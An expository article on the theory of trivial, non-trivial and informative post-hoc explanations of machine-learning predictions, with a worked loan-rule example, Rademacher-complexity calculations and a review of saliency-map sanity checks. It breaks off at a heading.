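# Trivial and non-trivial explanations: when an explanation rules out a model that fits the prediction

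## The test: which models are left after the explanation?

An explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction is *trivial* if every model that could have made the same prediction would have received the same explanation. It is *non-trivial* if it would be wrong for at least one of those models, because a reader can then rule that model out. The distinction is used in explainable machine learning, which develops ways to account for the output of trained models, and it applies to local post-hoc explanations. These are local because they concern one prediction, such as the refusal of one loan application, and post-hoc because a separate procedure produces them from the trained model.

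Several of these procedures are widely used. Gradient methods measure how steeply the model's output rises or falls as each input feature changes. SHAP, which borrows the Shapley value from game theory, divides the output among the features. An anchor is a simple rule that the input satisfies and for which the model gives the same answer on most other inputs that satisfy it. A counterfactual is an altered input that gets a different answer. Interest in all of them grew as automated systems began to influence who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview.

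Günther, Szabados and three colleagues at the University of Tübingen set out the definitions in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). One of the colleagues is Ulrike von Luxburg, a machine learning theorist who describes her research on her university page as giving formal guarantees for some algorithms and proving how others systematically fail.

Some explanation methods have guarantees for simple models. SHAP recovers the coefficients of a linear model, and so does LIME, which fits a simple approximation around the input. No comparable guarantees exist for deep neural networks and large random forests, where people most want an explanation. Günther and colleagues started from this gap and suspected that no better algorithm would close it. They conjecture informally that a model with a useful local post-hoc explanation at every input must already be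 simple.

To prove anything of the sort, the researchers needed a definition of "useful", and the existing quality criteria did not provide one. The many versions of faithfulness require an explanation to reflect the model. Stability criteria require that it not change erratically, and other criteria try to measure how easily people can use it. The researchers complain that none of these prevents a procedure from producing statements that are correct but uninformative, since even a restatement of the prediction is perfectly faithful. They wanted a criterion for whether the recipient learns something new about the model.

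### The candidate class and the two sets

Formally, the model is a function f, also called the decision function. Its input x is a list of numbers, such as a person's income, age and debts, and its output is a number. In regression, that number is the prediction. In yes-or-no classification, it is a score whose sign gives the answer. The input to explain is x₀, and the procedure returns an explanation E(f, x₀), such as a list of slopes, a rule or another input.

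The receiver starts with a *candidate class* F, the set of all models she thinks possible before she sees either the prediction or the explanation. She does not have f itself, but the definitions assume that it is in F. F could contain everything a random forest can learn, or only decision trees with at most three levels of questions, or every differentiable function that passes exactly through a known set of training data. F is much smaller for an auditor whom the developer has told that the model is a small tree than for an applicant who knows nothing about the lender's software.

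She then learns two things in order. The prediction comes first, and it removes every candidate that would have given a different output at x₀. The remainder is

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }.

Next comes the explanation. For each candidate g still on the list, imagine that someone runs the same procedure on g at the same input. If the result matches the explanation in hand, g stays, and otherwise it goes:

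F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }.

The receiver therefore has to know which procedure produced the explanation. The same three numbers exclude one set of models if they are slopes and another if they are Shapley values. Some procedures also use the distribution of the data, which the definition treats as the same for every candidate model.

That version suits methods such as gradients and SHAP, which return exactly one explanation for a given model and input. Anchors and counterfactuals are different, since several correct answers may exist. A refused applicant might be able to reverse the decision by earning more or by borrowing less, and a counterfactual method could report either. For these methods, write V(g, x₀) for the set of all explanations that are valid for g at x₀. The second condition then becomes membership in that set:

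F_explain = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(f, x₀) is in V(g, x₀) }.

This is the more lenient rule. Suppose the applicant learns that a certain rise in income would reverse the refusal. She rules out only the candidates for which that is false. A candidate for which it is true stays on her list, even if the software would have reported the smaller loan instead when run on that candidate.

F_explain is always a part of F_predict, because its members have to meet one more condition. The test for triviality is whether it is the whole. If F_explain = F_predict, the explanation has excluded nobody and is trivial. If F_explain is a proper subset of F_predict, in symbols F_explain ⊊ F_predict, it is non-trivial. (The introduction of the August 2025 paper prints the looser sign ⊆, which would make every explanation non-trivial. The formal definition has the strict sign.)

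Whether an explanation is trivial thus depends on both the explanation and what its receiver already knew. The same list of slopes can exclude most of one receiver's candidate models and none of another's, because the second receiver already knew the slopes. A claim that an explanation is non-trivial is therefore incomplete unless it names F.

The test is also very easy to pass, because an explanation only has to rule out one model from a class that is usually infinite, and that model may be one nobody took seriously. Günther and colleagues note that it can be easy to make a trivial explanation non-trivial by adding "stupid functions" to F for the explanation to rule out. Counting the remaining models does not help, because F_predict and F_explain are usually both infinite, so Günther and colleagues needed another way to compare the two sets.

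### Rademacher complexity

They took it from statistical learning theory. Rademacher complexity measures how rich a class of functions is by how well the class can match pure noise. Draw n inputs at random from the data distribution. Toss a fair coin for each to give it a label of +1 or −1, so that the labels have nothing to do with the inputs. Now search the whole class for the function whose outputs agree best with those labels, and record its score. Repeat with new inputs and new coin tosses, and average the scores. For a class G the result is

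Rₙ(G) = E_x E_σ [ sup over g in G of (1/n) · (σ₁g(x₁) + … + σₙg(xₙ)) ].

Here x₁ to xₙ are the random inputs and σ₁ to σₙ are the coin-toss labels. Each product σᵢg(xᵢ) is positive when the function's output has the same sign as the label and negative when it has the opposite sign. "Sup" (supremum) is the highest score that functions in the class reach or come arbitrarily close to. The two E's are averages, one over the inputs and one over the tosses, and are different from the E that stands for an explanation.

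A more varied class is more likely to contain a function that fits any given sequence of signs. *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) gives this as the intuition behind the measure. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) distinguishes an empirical version, for one fixed set of inputs, from a population version, which averages over all the sets one might draw. The formula above is the population version, which the definition of an informative explanation uses.

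If all outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity lies between 0 and 1. A class with a single function scores 0, because there is no other function to choose and coin tosses agree with a fixed function as often as they disagree, on average. A class that can reproduce every pattern of signs on every sample scores 1. Learning theorists use this number to bound the gap between a model's performance on training data and its performance on new data. If a class can fit coin tosses, a good fit to the training data is weak evidence that the model has learned anything. Günther and colleagues instead use the number to measure how much freedom the remaining candidates still have.

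For example, suppose every candidate outputs 1 at x₀ and a constant c at all other inputs, where c is −1, 0 or 1. Suppose also that the inputs come from a continuous distribution, so a random draw practically never lands on x₀. With n = 2, there are four equally likely pairs of labels. The best candidate for two pluses is c = 1, and the best for two minuses is c = −1, each with a score of 1. Every candidate scores 0 on the two mixed pairs, so the average of the best scores over the four pairs is 1/2.

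Removing the candidate c = 0 leaves the average unchanged, because that candidate was never needed to reach the best score. Removing c = −1 instead lowers the average to 1/4, because the best score for two minuses falls from 1 to 0. Each removal eliminates one of the three candidates, but only the second makes the class worse at fitting noise.

### Informative explanations

Günther and colleagues call an explanation *informative*, with respect to F and a fixed number n, if

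Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict).

In the toy case, an explanation that excludes only c = 0 is non-trivial but not informative, and one that excludes c = −1 is informative.

Günther and colleagues released the preprint containing this definition in August 2025. The preprint server now lists the paper as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, with an abstract that defines informativeness by restricted prediction behaviour. The two definitions may not always agree. Excluding c = 0, for example, restricts what the remaining candidates can predict, which fits the abstract's wording taken literally, but it leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged. From here on, "informative" means a strict drop in Rademacher complexity, as in the August 2025 version, and the results are those the researchers proved for that definition.

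Every informative explanation is non-trivial. For any sample of inputs and any labels, the best score in F_explain cannot exceed the best score in F_predict, because every function in F_explain is also in F_predict. Averaging over samples and labels preserves that order, so F_explain never has a higher Rademacher complexity than F_predict. An informative explanation makes the complexity strictly lower, so the two sets cannot be equal and F_explain must be a proper subset of F_predict. A non-trivial explanation is not always informative, as the toy case showed.

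The researchers use the same reasoning to prove that an explanation is informative. They look for a combination of inputs and labels that has a positive probability of occurring and on which F_explain does strictly worse, on average, than F_predict. F_explain is a subset of F_predict, so it does no better on any other combination. Its overall average must then be lower, provided the complexity of F_predict is finite, which is why the paper mostly assumes that outputs lie within fixed bounds.

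Proofs that an explanation is not informative often use a second lemma, which applies to classes whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. If the models left after the explanation can still match any labels on practically any random sample, then Rₙ(F_explain) is 1, the highest possible value, and Rₙ(F_predict) cannot be higher. The explanation is then not informative, however many models it removed. This happens easily when F is very large, because almost every excluded model has a near-copy that fits the explanation at x₀ and gives the same outputs on the sampled inputs.

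Any drop counts, however small, so an explanation can be "informative" while conveying very little. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework establishes whether an explanation transmits information, not how much, and they leave measurement to later work. The definition also doesn't identify the information or provide a method for extracting it. They regard this as an advantage for their negative results, which then hold whatever the receiver hoped to find out. They treat informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

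A "not informative" verdict also has a limit, because the definition treats F as a set without probabilities. A candidate that the receiver considers wildly improbable counts as much as the one she expects. If she believes that the model is probably smooth, a slope at x₀ may reasonably change her expectations about nearby inputs, even though F still contains jagged functions with the same slope. The definition does not capture that change. The verdict does establish that the explanation cannot give her a guarantee, which is a serious loss for an auditor who has reason to distrust the developer.

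Günther and colleagues also claim that if a receiver gets several explanations and each is non-informative, the whole collection is non-informative too. This is too strong as a general statement about their definition. Suppose two candidates output 1 everywhere except at one isolated input, where they differ, and the true model outputs 1 at x₀ and −1 elsewhere. One explanation might exclude only the first candidate and another only the second. Neither explanation alone lowers the complexity, since a function that is practically always 1 remains each time. Together they leave only the true model, with complexity 0. The claim does hold when F is so rich that, for any random labels, some candidate matches them and satisfies all the explanations at once.

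### What the receiver is uncertain about

The definitions measure what the receiver learns about the model, and the result can change if she is uncertain about something else. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) considers an ideal agent who faces a decision and already has the input features and the model's prediction. The paper treats the explanation as a fixed function of the features and the prediction. By a theorem of David Blackwell's, a signal that can be computed from signals the agent already has cannot improve her decision, so the explanation doesn't help her. This agent is uncertain about the state of the world, for instance whether a borrower will repay. Günther and colleagues' receiver is uncertain about f, and without f she cannot compute E(f, x₀). An explanation can therefore add nothing to a prediction of repayment and still rule out many models.

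The focus on the receiver's knowledge also changes the conjecture the researchers set out to prove, which was that a single model with useful explanations everywhere is simple. The definition measures how rich the class of models containing f is, not how simple f itself is. Even a straight line gets a non-informative gradient explanation if the receiver knows only that the model is differentiable. So the theorems come closer to showing that an ordinary local explanation is informative only if the receiver already knows that the model belongs to a restricted class, or gets a guarantee about a whole region along with the explanation. The researchers present the result as a first version of the conjecture, and they defend the move to classes as standard practice in learning theory, where arguments about a single unknown function are much harder.

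Günther and colleagues argue that the common procedures for local explanation all probe f at inputs other than x₀, whether in a small neighbourhood or across large parts of the data. The output therefore depends on what the model does at those inputs, which limits the models that could have produced it. This is their reply to the objection that a local explanation is only meant to give the reason for one decision, and that a refused applicant has no wish to reconstruct the lender's model. The reply is good, and it also applies to explanations in ordinary language. Telling an applicant that her loan was refused because of her debts implies something about how the model would treat a similar applicant with fewer debts, which is a claim about f at another input.

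## A loan rule with sixteen possible versions

In a small enough case, one can list and count the models in F_predict and F_explain. Suppose a lender considers only whether applicants have a job and whether they have savings. There are four types of applicant, which we assume are equally common: those with both, only a job, only savings, and neither.

A lending rule assigns "grant" or "refuse" to each of the four applicant types, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. The candidate class F contains all of them, even the absurd rule of lending only to people with neither a job nor savings. The lender's actual rule, which applicants do not know, is to lend to anyone with a job.

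An applicant has savings but no job, and the lender refuses her a loan. Eight of the sixteen rules would have approved her, so she can eliminate them. The other eight make up F_predict. The first column gives their numbers in a list of all sixteen rules, numbered from 0 to 15.

| Rule | Job and savings | Job only | Savings only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
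| 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse | grant |
| 4 | refuse | grant | refuse | refuse |
| 5 | refuse | grant | refuse | grant |
| 8 | grant | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 9 | grant | refuse | refuse | grant |
| 12 (the actual rule) | grant | grant | refuse | refuse |
| 13 | grant | grant | refuse | grant |

### Counting in bits

Suppose the lender now adds an explanation, a true statement about its rule. A candidate rule stays on the applicant's list if the statement is also true of that rule. Because the list is finite, the number of rules left is a simple measure of what she has learned.

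Balduzzi (2011), in *Falsification and future performance*, measures information in this way for any device that turns inputs into outputs. If a device can receive 144 different inputs, and only 9 of them lead to the output it has just given, the output supplies log₂ 144 − log₂ 9 = 4 bits of information about the input. The information is zero if every input leads to the same output, and it is greatest if only one input leads to the output observed. Applied to the loan rules, the formula is

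bits gained = log₂ (number of rules in F_predict / number of rules in F_explain).

The applicant starts with eight possible rules. Each bit of information halves the number left, so she needs three bits to find the right rule, one for each type of applicant whose treatment she does not know.

"The lender refused you" is true of all eight rules. It leaves eight and gives her 0 bits, so it is trivial.

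"The rule does not refuse everyone" eliminates only rule 0. Seven rules remain, and the gain is log₂ (8/7), or about 0.19 bits.

"With a job you would have got the loan" means that the rule lends to people with both a job and savings, since the applicant would keep her savings. This leaves four possible rules (8, 9, 12 and 13), so she gains 1 bit of information.

"Exactly one of the two types without savings gets the loan" also leaves four rules, 1, 4, 9 and 12, and is also worth 1 bit. A more natural way to say the same thing is that, among people without savings, having a job changes the outcome in one direction or the other.

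If the lender publishes the whole rule, one candidate is left and the gain is 3 bits.

Bits from separate statements add up only when the statements do not overlap. The job statement and the "exactly one" statement together leave rules 9 and 12, for a total of 2 bits. But once the applicant knows she would have got the loan with a job, she learns nothing from hearing that the rule does not refuse everyone, because she can already work that out.

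The counts also depend on F. Suppose the applicant is already sure that having a job or savings never counts against anyone. Then any rule that refuses her must also refuse people who have neither, and any rule that lends to people with only a job must also lend to people with both. Only rules 0, 8 and 12 of the eight meet these conditions. "The rule does not refuse everyone" now leaves 8 and 12, the same two that the job statement would leave, and the gain rises from 0.19 to 0.58 bits. The "exactly one" statement leaves only rule 12, so it gives this applicant as much information as publishing the rule would, although it only halved the list for someone who assumed nothing.

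### The same explanations under Rademacher complexity

Counting in bits gives every rule the same weight and does not reflect how common each type of applicant is, but Rademacher complexity depends on the mix of applicants. Here, with +1 for grant and −1 for refuse, it is the best score among the remaining rules, averaged over all draws of n applicants and all coin-toss labels.

Suppose n = 1. If the remaining rules disagree about the applicant drawn, one of them matches the label whatever it is, so the best score is 1. If they all treat her alike, they match the label half the time, so the score averages 0. The complexity at n = 1 is therefore the share of applicants about whom the remaining rules disagree.

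Before any explanation, the outcome is unsettled for 3/4 of applicant types, because the refusal settles it only for people with savings and no job. The job statement also settles it for people with both, so the share falls to 1/2. After the "exactly one" statement, the share is still 3/4, because for each of the other three types, some of the four surviving rules grant the loan and others refuse it. At n = 1, this explanation is non-trivial because it excludes half the candidates, but it is not informative because it doesn't settle the outcome for any further type of applicant.

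The difference appears at n = 2. There are 16 equally likely ordered pairs of types, and before the explanation they contribute as follows:

- In 6 pairs, the two types are different and both are open. Some rule matches any labels, so the average best score is 1.
- In 3 pairs, the same open type comes up twice. A rule can match both labels only if they are equal, which happens half the time, so the average is 1/2.
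- In 6 pairs, one type is open and the other is the refused applicant's own. The rules can always match the first label but have no choice about the second, so the average is again 1/2.
- In the last pair, both draws are of the refused applicant's type, and the average is 0.

The sum is 6 + 3/2 + 3 + 0 = 21/2. Dividing by 16 gives 21/32.

The "exactly one" statement affects only the two pairs that combine a person who has only a job with a person who has neither. The surviving rules must treat these two people differently, so they can match the labels if the labels differ but score 0 if the labels are equal. The average for each pair drops from 1 to 1/2, which lowers the total by 1 and the complexity to 19/32. The explanation is now informative. If the receiver later finds out how the lender treats one of the two applicants, she will know how it treats the other.

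"The rule does not refuse everyone" still has no effect at n = 2. Removing rule 0 matters only when it fits the labels better than every other rule, and for that the sample must contain all three open types, each with the label −1. If one type is missing, another rule refuses the types that did come up, grants the missing one and scores just as well. So nothing can happen before n = 3. With three draws, the chance of getting the three types in some order is 6/64, and the chance of three minuses is 1/8. When both happen, rule 0 would have scored 1, while the best remaining rule gets one of the three labels wrong and scores 1/3. The drop in complexity is

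6/64 × 1/8 × 2/3 = 1/128.

The table gives all the values.

| Explanation | Rules left | Bits gained | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender refused you | 8 | 0 | 3/4 | 21/32 | 75/128 |
| The rule does not refuse everyone | 7 | 0.19 | 3/4 | 21/32 | 74/128 |
| With a job you would have got the loan | 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 14/32 | 50/128 |
| Exactly one of the two types without savings gets the loan | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 19/32 | 65/128 |
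| The full rule | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only values in the same column can be compared. The values in the first row fall from left to right, although the class of rules does not change, because larger samples contain more repeated types and no rule can match opposite labels for the same type.

The job statement and the "exactly one" statement are worth one bit each, but the job statement lowers the complexity more in every column, and would at any n. Either statement leaves the rules with two free choices. After the job statement, one choice covers people with only a job and the other covers people with neither. After the "exactly one" statement, one choice covers people with both a job and savings, and the other covers both types without savings at once. This last choice is fitted to the labels of two types, and a choice fitted to more random labels achieves a higher total on average.

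Balduzzi describes both ways of counting in terms of labellings. Empirical VC-entropy is the logarithm of the number of labellings of a fixed sample that a class fits perfectly. On a sample with each of the four types once, it is 3 for the eight rules in F_predict and 2 after either of the one-bit statements, so the bits gained equal the drop in VC-entropy. Rademacher complexity is a weighted count of the labellings that a class fits well, with partial weight for near misses. On this sample, it is also the same after either one-bit statement, at 1/2. The two Rademacher values differ in the table because random samples rarely contain each type exactly once.

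How much the job statement lowers the complexity can depend heavily on the mix of applicants. If 1% of applicants had both a job and savings, the statement would still halve the list, but at n = 1 it would lower the complexity by just 0.01. If no applicants had both, it would still eliminate four rules but would not lower the complexity at any n.

### When every non-trivial explanation is informative

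By n = 3, every non-trivial explanation in the table is informative. More generally, if there are a finite number m of possible inputs, each with a positive probability, and every model outputs +1 or −1, then every non-trivial explanation is informative for all n ≥ m − 1.

The proof starts with a non-trivial explanation, which eliminates at least one model h that gave the right prediction at x₀. A sample can include each of the m − 1 other inputs at least once, with coin-toss labels that all equal h's outputs. This may be very unlikely, but it has positive probability because every input can come up and every sequence of labels can occur.

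The model h would score 1 on this combination. Every model in F_explain matches h at x₀, because they all give the prediction that the receiver saw. But none of them is h, so each must differ from h at some other input. That input is in the sample, so the model gets at least one label wrong. Each wrong label changes a term in the sum from +1 to −1, so no model in F_explain can score more than 1 − 2/n.

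The best score in F_explain is thus lower than the best score in F_predict on a combination with positive probability, which is enough to make the explanation informative.

The loan example shows that m − 1 is the best possible general threshold, since m is 4 and "the rule does not refuse everyone" first becomes informative at n = 3. Some theorems by Günther and colleagues have thresholds of the same kind. One, about Shapley values for functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid, requires at least as many sample points as there are cells that don't contain x₀, because the proof uses a sample with a point in each of those cells.

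The proof fails if any of its conditions is dropped. If some applicants never occur, eliminating rules that differ only in how they treat those applicants has no effect on the complexity, as shown earlier. Elimination can also have no effect if models can give intermediate outputs. In the earlier toy case with the constants −1, 0 and 1, removing 0 never changed the complexity, and this would hold whether there were four inputs or infinitely many. If there are infinitely many inputs, no sample can include them all, and an eliminated model may always have a surviving near-copy that agrees with it on the sample. So for yes/no models whose inputs all have positive probability, an explanation can be non-trivial without being informative only if n is small or there are infinitely many inputs.

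Günther and colleagues write that the choice of n is often not very important, provided it is large enough to exclude some trivial situations. In the loan example this is true in one sense, since no verdict changes after n = 3. But from that point "informative" means the same as "non-trivial", so the stricter definition no longer has an advantage. "The rule does not refuse everyone" now counts as informative, though hardly anyone would regard it as an explanation of a refusal. Only the size of the drop still distinguishes it from the job statement (1/128 against 25/128), and the definition does not take that size into account.

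The drops can also be extremely small. With five yes/no questions, there are 32 types of applicant. If all rules are candidates, an explanation that eliminates only one rule in F_predict has no effect until n = 31, where it lowers the complexity by about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. With twenty questions, there are 1,048,576 types, and the theorem guarantees a drop only once n reaches 1,048,575. For a model with many inputs, the guarantee in the finite case is therefore of little use to anyone who wants to learn something from an explanation.

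### A rule's number in a catalogue

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant, "We applied rule 12." The lender numbers each rule by writing 1 for each type that gets the loan and 0 for each type that does not, in the order of the columns in the first table. The actual rule is 1100, which is binary for 12.

The explanation "We applied rule 12" leaves only the lender's actual rule in F_explain, because only one rule has that number. The applicant gains 3 bits, and the complexity falls to 0 at every n. This explanation scores the same on both measures as "We lend to anyone with a job."

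The catalogue number is as good in practice only for a reader who has the catalogue or knows how the lender built it. The definitions set no limit on the effort the receiver needs to work out which models remain. Günther and colleagues argue that no later presentation can make up for information that an explanation lacks. The catalogue number contains all the information, but in a form that most applicants could not use.

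An applicant may find part of the number easier to read than the whole. If she knows only that the last binary digit stands for people with neither a job nor savings, she can see that 12 is even and conclude that the lender refuses them. That leaves her with rules 0, 4, 8 and 12, so she gains 1 of the 3 bits.

Whether a rule is readable also depends on how people describe the inputs. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* gives an example with three yes/no features. A rule that checks whether an odd number of them are true is complicated to express in those features and takes a large decision tree. Describing the same cases with three new features, one of which is whether that number is odd, makes the rule trivial to state. Rademacher complexity is the same under both descriptions because it depends only on which outputs the models give to which cases.

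Full disclosure can be unreadable for the same reason, even though it leaves exactly one possible rule. If a lender asks twenty yes/no questions, the rule's catalogue number needs one binary digit for each type of applicant, so it can run to about 316,000 decimal digits.

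## Explanations that repeat the prediction or ignore the model

The explanation "We applied rule 12" excludes every rule but one, although few applicants could work out which rule that is. Other explanations are easy to read but exclude nothing. Günther and colleagues give several examples, and the refused applicant with savings and no job could receive any of them.

The simplest trivial explanation is the prediction itself, E(f, x₀) = f(x₀). In the loan example, it rules out none of her eight remaining rules. A paraphrase such as "Your application did not meet our lending criteria" rules out none of them either.

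Whether a score is a trivial explanation depends on how F_predict is defined. In the formal definition, F_predict contains the candidates that give exactly the same output as f, and a classifier's output is its score, so repeating the score is trivial. But an applicant may know only that the lender refused her. If the lender reveals that her score was −0.9 and the threshold was 0, she can exclude every candidate that would have refused her by a narrow margin. For her, it makes more sense to define F_predict by the yes-or-no answer, which makes the score a non-trivial explanation.

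An explanation that restates the prediction is perfectly faithful, because it depends on f and isn't made up. Faithfulness concerns the match between one model and its explanation, so checking it can show that an explanation is false but not that it is empty. Detecting an empty explanation requires asking what explanation a different model with the same prediction would have received.

Faithfulness still matters, because an explanation with no connection to f cannot exclude any candidate. But the explanation must depend on f through more than the value f(x₀).

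### Explanations that have nothing to do with the model

Suppose the lender's software reports whichever item in the application has the largest number. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the applicant has a 0 for her job and a 1 for her savings, so the software reports "savings". It would report the same thing under all eight rules. The report is also misleading, because savings play no part in the actual rule, which is to lend to anyone with a job.

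More sophisticated methods can have the same fault. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of data points varies most. A lender could run it on applicants similar to this one and report, say, that income and debt tend to rise together among them. Another method might estimate which variables influence each other near x₀ and return one of them. Either result could be true, but it would describe the applicants and stay the same if the lender replaced its model with any other that gave the same answer.

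The last example from Günther and colleagues is a plausible reason that the provider invents without looking at f. Suppose a clerk who has never seen the lending rule writes, "With a job you would have got the loan." The sentence happens to be true, but it no longer gives the applicant the one bit of information it gave when someone had checked it against the rule, because the clerk might have written it whatever the rule was. She cannot tell the difference from the wording. If she assumes the sentence was checked, she will rule out four of her eight candidate rules. If the lender's rule had been to refuse everyone, she would have ruled out the true one.

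A method can also return the whole input as its explanation. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, call this the "trivial explainer". They study explanations that list feature values sufficient for a classification, at least among the cases in a dataset. The full list of an input's values is always sufficient, whatever the classifier, so this explanation is also trivial in the sense used here. They judge it useless to users, yet it satisfies six of the ten formal properties they propose for explainers, though not the requirement that explanations contain nothing unnecessary. A method that takes the classifier into account can still return nearly the whole input. In one of their examples, such a method needs 14 of an antelope's 16 features to explain why it is classified as a mammal.

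Amgoud and colleagues use "trivial" only for this explainer and, once, for one that returns nothing. They do not define the term by which models an explanation rules out. It has a separate technical meaning in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), a paper by Azzolin and three colleagues on neural networks that process graphs.

### Which methods are always trivial

Someone who knew x₀ and the prediction, but not f, could have produced any of these explanations. For methods that return exactly one explanation for each model and input, that is also the general condition. A method is trivial at x₀ for every model in F exactly when there is some function h such that

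E(g, x₀) = h(x₀, g(x₀)) for every g in F.

To prove one direction, suppose h exists, and take any f in F and any g in F_predict. Then g(x₀) = f(x₀), so h returns the same explanation for both. Hence g is also in F_explain, and the explanation rules out no model in F_predict.

Conversely, suppose the explanation is trivial for every model in F. Then any two candidates with the same prediction have the same explanation, since otherwise each one's explanation would exclude the other. For every output y that some candidate gives at x₀, define h(x₀, y) as the explanation shared by all candidates with that output. This h gives the right explanation for every candidate.

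The function h may depend on the data distribution, the details of the procedure and anything else that is the same for all candidates. The result requires only that x₀ and the prediction determine the explanation, even if working it out would take years.

The proof treats each prediction separately, so a method can be trivial for one outcome and non-trivial for another. For example, a lender might send everyone it refuses the same letter, which is trivial, but calculate slopes for the people it accepts, which may be non-trivial. Among candidates with the same prediction, though, either all receive trivial explanations or none do. If two of them receive different explanations, any explanation given to a third must differ from at least one of those two.

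When several explanations can be valid for the same model, the condition requires the set of valid explanations, V(g, x₀), to be the same for all candidates g with the same prediction. The clerk's explanations meet this condition because nobody checks his sentences against the rule, so every sentence is acceptable for every rule.

### How the candidate class affects the result

If the receiver already knows the model, then F = {f}, so F_predict and F_explain both contain only f. Every explanation is then trivial, even a printout of the entire model. A gradient is trivial even if the receiver knows only the slopes, as in Günther and colleagues' example of a class of linear functions that all have a slope of 1 in every feature.

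An engineer who uses explanations to debug her own neural network has all of its weights, so on a strict reading F = {f} and she can learn nothing from any explanation. Günther and colleagues nevertheless apply their negative results to developers who debug their own models. That makes sense only if F reflects what a developer understands about her model's behaviour, not everything she could in principle compute from its weights.

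Enlarging F can make a trivial explanation non-trivial, but it can never do the reverse. If an explanation is non-trivial with respect to F, then F contains some model g that gives the right prediction and for which the explanation is wrong. Every larger class also contains g, so the explanation is non-trivial there too. In the other direction, take the class of linear functions with slopes of 1 and add a single function that has the same value at x₀ but a slope of 2. The gradient now excludes the newcomer. (Informativeness behaves differently, and a larger class can destroy it.)

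This is why Günther and colleagues warn against "stupid functions". Someone who wants to advertise a method as non-trivial can add to F a copy of the lender's model with a microscopic spike beside the applicant's data point, so that the slope there is a million times too steep. The explanation rules out this copy, so the method counts as non-trivial. Günther and colleagues do not define which functions are stupid and rely on informativeness instead.

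If an explanation depends only on x₀ and the prediction, adding functions to F cannot make it non-trivial, because the same h works for every added function. Such an explanation is trivial for every receiver. To prove that a method's explanations are trivial in this way, it is enough to check the class of all functions, because an explanation that rules out nothing in that class cannot rule out anything in a smaller one.

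### When the receiver knows everything except the outcome

The result about h looks much like Proposition 1 of *Explanations are a Means to an End*, the theorem that an explanation cannot help an ideal agent who has the features and the prediction. The paper considers one fixed model at a time, so it can write every explanation as a function of those two things. Once f is fixed, anything a procedure computes from f and x₀ depends only on x₀, and the notation can omit f. Read literally, without the fixed model, this notation would make every explanation trivial, including SHAP and LIME, which are among the paper's examples.

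A corollary is that an agent who has all the features the model uses gains nothing from the model's prediction either. This result depends on the theorem's strong assumption that the agent knows the true joint distribution of features and outcomes, which lets her make the best possible forecast without the model.

Ordinary people do not use information this well, and even a trivial explanation can change their decisions. The paper reanalyses an experiment by Lai and Tan in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Some participants saw heatmaps from LIME, which highlighted the words that influenced the model's prediction, and others saw heatmaps that highlighted random words. The random heatmaps raised accuracy by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10), and the LIME heatmaps raised it by 10 points (7 to 13).

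A random heatmap is trivial because any pattern of highlighting could have accompanied any model. The improvement therefore cannot have come from information about the model. The participants were poor at the task without help, so almost any intervention could have worked. A rise in users' accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is non-trivial. The absence of a rise is also weak evidence that an explanation is trivial, because people may not use the information they get. The same paper cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions people made with AI help.

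### Testing explanations on networks with random weights

Well before 2025, researchers were testing whether explanations ignore the model. The best-known experiment concerns saliency maps, images that highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that researchers often judged these maps by how they looked. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, produces similar outlines without using any classifier. An outline of a bird can therefore seem like a good explanation of the answer "bird" even if it ignores the model.

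"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposed two tests. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers and compares the saliency maps from before and after. It does this cumulatively, from the output layer down to the input, and also one layer at a time. The second shuffles the labels of the training data and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. This network can only guess on new images, so if its maps resemble those of a properly trained network, the maps cannot reflect any real relationship between images and labels.

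The researchers ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network for recognising objects in photographs, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The table gives the main results.

| Method | What it computes | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How steeply the class score changes with each pixel | The map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | A coarse map from gradients at the last convolutional layer | The map changes substantially |
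| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | The picture looks similar, but the signs are scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients averaged on the way from a blank image to the real one, multiplied by each pixel's change | The picture looks similar, but the signs are scrambled |
| Guided backpropagation | A gradient whose negative parts are set to zero as the calculation moves back through the layers | The map barely changes |
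| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | The map barely changes |

The results for the two middle methods depended on the measure. After several stages of randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the map. The rank correlation between the old and new maps also stayed high if the researchers ignored plus and minus signs, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

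Multiplication by the input explains much of the resemblance. When a digit is on a black background, the background pixels are 0, so gradient × input is 0 there for every network. That part of the map depends only on x₀ and is trivial, although a viewer sees it as the outline of the digit.

Outlines can also come from a network's architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a tiny network that passes a single 3 × 3 filter over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine results around it are positive. In a uniform region this pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter's weights are random. Such a map may still reveal something about the architecture, and could exclude some networks if F contained networks with different architectures.

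### Criticism of the test and later work

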